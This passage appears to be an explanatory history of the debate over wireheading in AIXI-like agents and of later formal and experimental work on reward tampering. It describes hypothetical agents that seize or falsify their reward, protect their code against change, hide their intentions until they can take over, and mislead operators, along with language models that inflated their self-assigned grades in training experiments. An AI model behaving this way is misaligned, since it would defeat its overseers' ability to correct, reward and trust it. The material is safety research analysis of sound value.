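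Yudkowsky also explained why Goertzel might reasonably trust a theory that he could not see. If an expert can explain only some conclusions, a listener can test those and use the results to judge the rest. The Prisoner's Dilemma challenge was one conclusion that could be tested. Yudkowsky said he had seen at once that AIXI could not handle what he called "Golden correlations", an idea he had explained to only two other people. He had then turned this into an example that anyone could examine.

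This is a sensible way to treat experts, but the sample was weak evidence for the conclusion, because someone who can find a flaw in how AIXI plays against its copy may still be wrong about how long the critical string is. Yudkowsky had also chosen the sample himself, and Goertzel didn't accept the claim it was meant to support. In his message of 10 May 2003 to Hibbard, Yudkowsky called his published theory of Friendly AI "confessedly incomplete" and said he did not have the full specification. Goertzel had good reason to take the warning seriously, but little reason to share Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

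### The argument with Hibbard, and the speed of takeoff

Yudkowsky had made a similar argument against reward on SL4 in December 2002. Hibbard (2002), in *FAI and SSSM*, proposed machines that learn by treating human happiness as positive reinforcement and unhappiness as negative. Yudkowsky (2002) replied under the same title that such a system would freeze its goals as soon as it could modify itself.

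His argument concerned a system that judges every plan by its present goals, which past rewards have shaped. Suppose the system wants to make people laugh and notices that one of its components could change this goal after some future reward. With a different goal it would make fewer people laugh, so it judges the component harmful and removes it. AIXI-tl would instead protect the source of its reward. In both cases the people who give the reward lose their influence, but a designer who guarded only against a system seizing its reward could miss the risk that a system would remove the component that lets rewards change its goals.

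Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky was overlooking temporal credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a later reward. A robust solution needs a model of the world, and Hibbard expected planning to emerge from that. Yudkowsky said that he had already assumed such a model and did not see how it changed anything. He was right about his own example, in which foresight leads the system to remove the component. Yudkowsky later told Goertzel that Hibbard's reply was an example of how people dismiss flaws.

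By May 2003 the argument with Hibbard had moved to politics. Hibbard wanted governments to regulate AI, and thought they would have time because he expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and a rapid rise to superintelligence. Yudkowsky told Hibbard he was worried about a different kind of AI, one that rapidly improves itself. He did not believe officials could tell from a design whether it was safe.

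Goertzel thought the key division was over this speed. In a message of 23 May, which Hibbard quotes, he contrasted people who find a "hard takeoff" reasonably likely with those who expect a gradual "soft takeoff". In a hard takeoff, one AI system improves itself very fast after a radical insight. A soft takeoff offers many obvious safeguards that a hard one doesn't. Goertzel himself projected "a semi-hard takeoff, which doesn't really bring much reassurance".

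The speed of AI improvement also explains part of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. If AI improves slowly, its makers have more time to catch a system that misbehaves while it is weak, so learning by experiment is less risky. But Goertzel did not count on a slow takeoff, and silent failure could happen even in a slow one, because a patient AI could wait ten years for its chance. More time alone would also not settle the two men's disagreement over whether observation could reveal an AI's real goals at all.

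### Goertzel's later position

Goertzel later worked with the institute he had argued against. In 2008 it helped fund OpenCog, an open-source project that grew out of Novamente's software, and for a time he held the title of director of research at the institute. He was still one of its advisors when he set out his disagreement in a blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). The "Scary Idea" was that building advanced general AI without a provably safe design, or something close to it, was highly likely to end the human race.

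He had seen no clear argument for this, so he put one together from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level, and people could do little to stop it.
- A hard takeoff that starts from an AI without provable safety will probably end badly for humans.

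Goertzel found the first claim reasonably plausible but agreed much less with the others. He said human values had changed greatly over time and seemed robust to him. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before some AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human. As in 2003, he insisted that showing something is possible is very different from showing it is likely.

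He also doubted that provable safety was feasible. A proof about a mathematical model of a computer applies to a real one only if current physics is right, and nobody knew how to define "safety" precisely enough for a proof to use. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he considered a possible path to provable safety, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical. He suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be partly unpredictable.

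Goertzel proposed instead to build early systems such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and video game characters, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to create a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technologies. He was more worried about malicious people misusing early systems than about hard takeoffs. He also saw delay as harmful, because he expected advanced AI to cure diseases and extend lives.

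The plan is more definite than Goertzel's 2003 replies, and it leaves room for the theory Yudkowsky wanted, but only after the experiments. Yudkowsky's old objection still applies, because the four premises don't include the possibility that an AI might behave well only while it is weak. That possibility would matter most to someone who planned to learn about ethics by watching toddler-like AIs.

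In January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, began a public dialogue with Goertzel. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) starts with views the two seemed to share: involuntary death is bad and the right technology can prevent it, people can improve themselves by merging with technology, and humanity is on a risky course.

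## What did later research on wireheading find?

Researchers published the first formal arguments about wireheading in AIXI-like agents in 2011, eight years after Yudkowsky and Goertzel's exchange. By then, more than one person could claim credit for the informal argument.

### Who noticed the problem first?

Wei Dai raised a version of the wireheading problem with Hutter in April 2002, in reply to Hutter's invitation to discuss his work. Dai pointed out that something in the agent's environment has to judge its decisions. Unless the judge is as intelligent as the agent, the agent can exploit the judge's weaknesses and collect reward without achieving anything, much as drug abusers do. Assuming a smart enough judge only moves the problem elsewhere. Dai did not suggest that the agent would harm anyone. In a later online comment, someone who was very probably Dai wrote that Hutter never responded.

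In 2012 Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter, "after some discussion with SIAI personnel" (the Singularity Institute), had realized that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button. When a reader who knew Hutter slightly asked him about this, Hutter answered "I never said that" and called these "mainly open questions".

Yudkowsky agreed that the denial should be public. He thought Hutter tended to "unconvince himself of things", and noted that people often believe they have always held their present views. But he accepted that he might have misremembered. He recalled "pretty strongly" that Hutter had answered the concern with an equation for a variant of AIXI that discounts future reward very steeply. This agent would stay in its box pressing its button as long as it expected no disturbance in the next five seconds. If reward lost half its value with each second of delay, for example, reward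 after the first five seconds would carry about 3% of the total weight. Yudkowsky proposed that he and Hutter record a public dialogue.

The surviving evidence doesn't show who was right. Carl Shulman, who had helped with Yudkowsky's 2012 article, remembered overhearing a similar conversation that ended in agreement, but it was with the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, not Hutter. Hutter had accepted in his book that agents might manipulate the people who reward them. By one listener's account, he said at a 2010 conference that he could prove in some cases, but not all, that AIXI would not wirehead. That fits "open questions" better than it fits a change of mind.

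Hutter later co-wrote a paper that came much closer to Yudkowsky's claim. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter wrote that AIXI eventually degenerates into "reward hijacking". They described a reward maximizer that takes over the world, neutralizes people as threats, and gives itself the maximum reward for the rest of its life.

### The delusion box

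Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that reinforcement learning in the real world can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward. This goal will often conflict with people's goals, as when an agent replaces the people who reward it. Dewey instead proposed "value learners", agents that start out not knowing what they should maximize and work it out from evidence, so their designers must specify what counts as evidence.

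In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, presented at the same conference, Ring and Orseau gave the agent a "delusion box", which sits between the agent and the rest of its environment. Each action consists of an ordinary action and a program that the box runs on the next observation before the agent receives it. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to produce any observation or reward.

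Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan as AIXI does but maximize different things. AIXI itself is a reinforcement-learning agent.

| Agent | What it maximizes | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it receives | Yes, to set its reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal early, judged by its observations | Yes, to show itself the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Yes, to make its inputs predictable |
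| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible environments it can rule out | Not consistently |

Let P be the probability the reinforcement-learning agent assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. Using the box is worth at least P × 1, and not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1. Using the box is therefore worth more whenever P is above 1/(2 − r), which is about 0.91 for r = 0.9 and 0.67 for r = 0.5.

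The agent may start using the box sooner than the formula implies, because the formula assumes that if there is no box, an agent that doesn't try to use one earns a perfect reward. If the agent instead expected a reward of 0.5 for not using the box, whether or not it existed, using it would give a higher expected reward once P passed 0.5. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored enough for P to rise as high as the argument needs. AIXI is not guaranteed to explore that much, so their result leaves this gap in the argument about AIXI-tl.

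The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence to use the box. Its reward for reaching the goal halves with every step of delay. If it can fake the goal in 3 steps but needs 10 to reach it honestly, it will use the box once its confidence, P, exceeds 1/128. The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from inputs it has made up.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, where the agent either keeps its program or becomes a "simpleton" that always receives zero reward, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. The box already gives it full reward, so it can lose reward only if its program is replaced. The agent needs to falsify only its reward, so it can still watch for threats, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking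 agents lose sight of the real environment when they use the box. This supports the view that AIXI-tl would go on protecting itself after taking control of its reward, though Ring and Orseau did not show that it would attack people.

They suggested that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for general AI. But people couldn't direct it with rewards, so it would be hard to use for anything besides gaining knowledge. Nothing in its goal would stop it from harming people to learn more, either.

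There is little sign that the 2003 emails influenced this work. Ring and Orseau list six references, none by Yudkowsky. Dewey cites a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky on AI risk, but not the emails. Ring worked at IDSIA, the Swiss institute where Hutter had developed AIXI, so he could have heard the argument by word of mouth, but that is a guess.

### Hibbard's goals about the world

Bill Hibbard wanted an agent that would avoid the delusion box and still do useful work. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), he used his own dogs as an example. He couldn't see or hear them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. He was evaluating his mental model of the dogs, not what he was perceiving. Because he cared about the dogs themselves, he had a reason to avoid delusions that would make the model wrong.

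His agent works in two steps. It first finds the program q that best explains its history h, favoring shorter programs. It then considers each possible history z of the program's internal states and averages their utility, which is a number for how good each one is:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if the dogs are well and 0 if they aren't, and the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that they are well. Its expected utility is then 0.8. Feeding the dogs might raise this number, but holding a photograph of happy dogs in front of the agent's camera would not, because an accurate model of the world would include the photograph and who put it there.

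Dai had asked for something like this in 2002: an agent whose objectives concern the internal state of the environment, not just the information it receives. Otherwise, Dai argued, the theory could not explain why people care about what happens after they die. Dai expected this to be very difficult because there was little theory about the internal states of arbitrary programs. The difficulty arises in AIXI, where one program might describe the world as atoms and another as something quite different, so a designer can't simply point to the part that represents a dog.

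Hibbard dealt with this by assuming that designers know something about the environment in advance. They describe the things they care about in words, pictures or other data, and the agent looks for matching structures in the model it has learned. If it finds none, it fails or keeps searching. The method can't work if the designers know nothing about the environment. Hibbard demonstrated it with two simple examples but did not give a general proof.

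Hibbard also proved, under some common assumptions, that such an agent would not choose to change its utility function. Yudkowsky had made a similar prediction in 2002 when objecting to Hibbard's reward-learning machines. Stable goals are an advantage if the designers specified them correctly, but they make a mistake much harder to fix. The two men were still arguing about reinforcement learning in June 2006, so there is at least a documented link between them, but Hibbard presented his 2012 paper as an answer to Dewey and to Ring and Orseau.

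### Reward as evidence of what people want

Hibbard's method still requires the designer to specify what the agent should value, which is difficult for an aim like "make humans happy". Rewarding an agent when it does well is much easier. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) tried to keep this convenience with an agent that treats the reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, which represents what the people giving the reward want.

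This doesn't prevent wireheading by itself, because the agent can falsify the evidence. In one of their examples, a chess-playing agent can either keep the position neutral or lose. It thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 to its users and a one-third chance that losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. If the agent loses and sets its reward sensor to 1, it will conclude from the false reading that its users like it to lose. It therefore values this plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position.

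Everitt and Hutter's solution uses two predictions of reward. The first is the reward that will actually arrive, including any effect of tampering. The second is the reward that the users would give, based on what the agent believes about their wishes. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state that might result. If it loses and tampers with the sensor, the first prediction gives a reward of 1 with certainty, but the second gives that reward a probability of only one third, so the rule forbids this plan. Losing without tampering is allowed, but its value is ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, so the agent keeps the position neutral instead.

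They proved that the value of any permitted action depends only on the states it might lead to and the agent's current beliefs about what people want, so the agent can't make an action look better by planning to falsify the reward. The result requires that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is working properly, and that at least one action passes the test. For the agent to learn from its rewards as intended, tampering must also never happen by accident.

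In a small computer simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always falsified its reward to get the maximum of 3. The new agent chose only permitted actions, and under most settings none of these involved tampering. The theory covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, so it does not address Yudkowsky's main worry, which was an agent that behaves well for a long time while it waits for a chance to take control.

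### Sealing the agent in a room

Cohen and colleagues kept reward as the agent's goal but tried to remove any benefit from seizing power. Their design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The operator reads its messages and types in replies and rewards. BoMAI works in episodes and tries to maximize only the current episode's reward. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn zero reward.

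BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then its rewards for the episode are fixed. Taking over the world therefore wouldn't increase those rewards, even if BoMAI had a plan that would work.

The researchers identified a way this could fail. BoMAI has to learn where its reward comes from, and might conclude that its reward is whatever number is stored in the computer's memory, even if someone changes that number later. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would eventually alter the memory. BoMAI can't rule out this hypothesis from experience as long as nobody has tampered with the memory.

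They therefore penalized hypotheses that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. A hypothesis that tracks the outside world as well as the room should need more memory than one that tracks only the room. The penalty multiplies a hypothesis's weight by a number β, between 0 and 1, for each memory cell it uses. If β is ½, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024.

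Cohen and colleagues proved that as β approaches 0, making the penalty more severe, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless hypotheses approaches 1. An agent that plans with a harmless hypothesis has no reason to seek power outside the room. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate harmful hypothesis needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the world. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer and that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true one.

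The memory assumption is plausible but unproven. The researchers found that among the better programs on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, those for larger environments used more memory, which supports the assumption only indirectly. The theorem also does not establish how long BoMAI takes to become harmless, so it might be dangerous in early episodes. Like AIXI, BoMAI needs far too much computation to build. Even if it worked as intended, it would have a reason to give the operator convincing answers, whether or not they were correct.

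### Reward tampering in trained systems

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, applied the argument about reward to AI that companies train by reinforcement learning. During training, the reward is a number in a computer's memory. A system that understood this could notice that all its past successes came with a high number in that location. If it could write the number itself, it could get the maximum reward at every step, whether or not it did what people asked.

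The system would do best to hide its intentions until it had a workable plan to take over, as in the argument about AIXI-tl. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne for the formal result that, under "mild assumptions", the policy with the highest long-term reward tampers with the reward mechanism.

Training does not necessarily find an optimal policy. A system that had never tampered with its reward would need to know enough about computers and machine learning to predict that tampering would work. Bengio and colleagues expect systems to become more likely to have this knowledge, because AI companies want them to be good at AI research. They also report that existing models have shown weak forms of reward tampering in artificial test scenarios.

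Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested a much simpler case. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit arithmetic, classify film reviews as positive or negative, and summarize news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions:

- **Control:** the model received a reward based on an outside measure of its answer.
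- **Honest:** the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect its reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's own grade was its reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95, while its real score stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting also measured how far the average grade exceeded the average real score. For summaries, the gap was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it wasn't. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and control over the reward added about 0.37. For film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the gap was about 0.20 when models set their own reward.

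Cheating did not always replace the task. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

The experiment shows that training can teach a model to exploit a reward it controls, but not that a model would seek such control. Africa and Ting let the models set their own reward, and cheating took no planning and carried no risk. They also note that larger models might refrain from cheating or cheat more subtly.

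### Do trained systems want reward?

Hutter defined AIXI-tl to seek reward, but developers don't write that goal into a neural network. They use reward during training to adjust the network so that it repeats actions that scored well, and the resulting system may pursue something other than reward. This is the main objection to applying the argument about AIXI-tl to modern AI.

Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that supports the objection. Researchers trained an agent in a video game and rewarded it only for collecting a coin, which was usually at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end anyway. It had learned a goal that matched the reward in training, but it was not trying to get the reward.

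They reply that a more intelligent system might reinterpret its training. It could realize that the reward mechanism was behind all its past successes, and that controlling the mechanism would bring more reward than obedience had. They compare the system to a bear cub that does tricks for fish but can simply take the fish once it has grown into a grizzly.

The comparison assumes part of what the reply is meant to prove. A bear wants fish before anyone trains it, but a network doesn't start out wanting a high number in a memory location. A system that wanted to reach the end of the level could understand its reward mechanism perfectly and still have no interest in it. The reply works for systems that have come to value reward itself, but experiments are needed to find out whether training produces such systems.

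Even if the objection is right, a system with some other unintended goal could still fail silently, as the selfish AI does in Yudkowsky's story. Yudkowsky's later concern about reinforcement learning is also broader than reward seizure. He argues that people who train an AI to win at chess don't know what goals it is learning. It might learn to value reward, or something as odd as chessboards with more white pieces than black.
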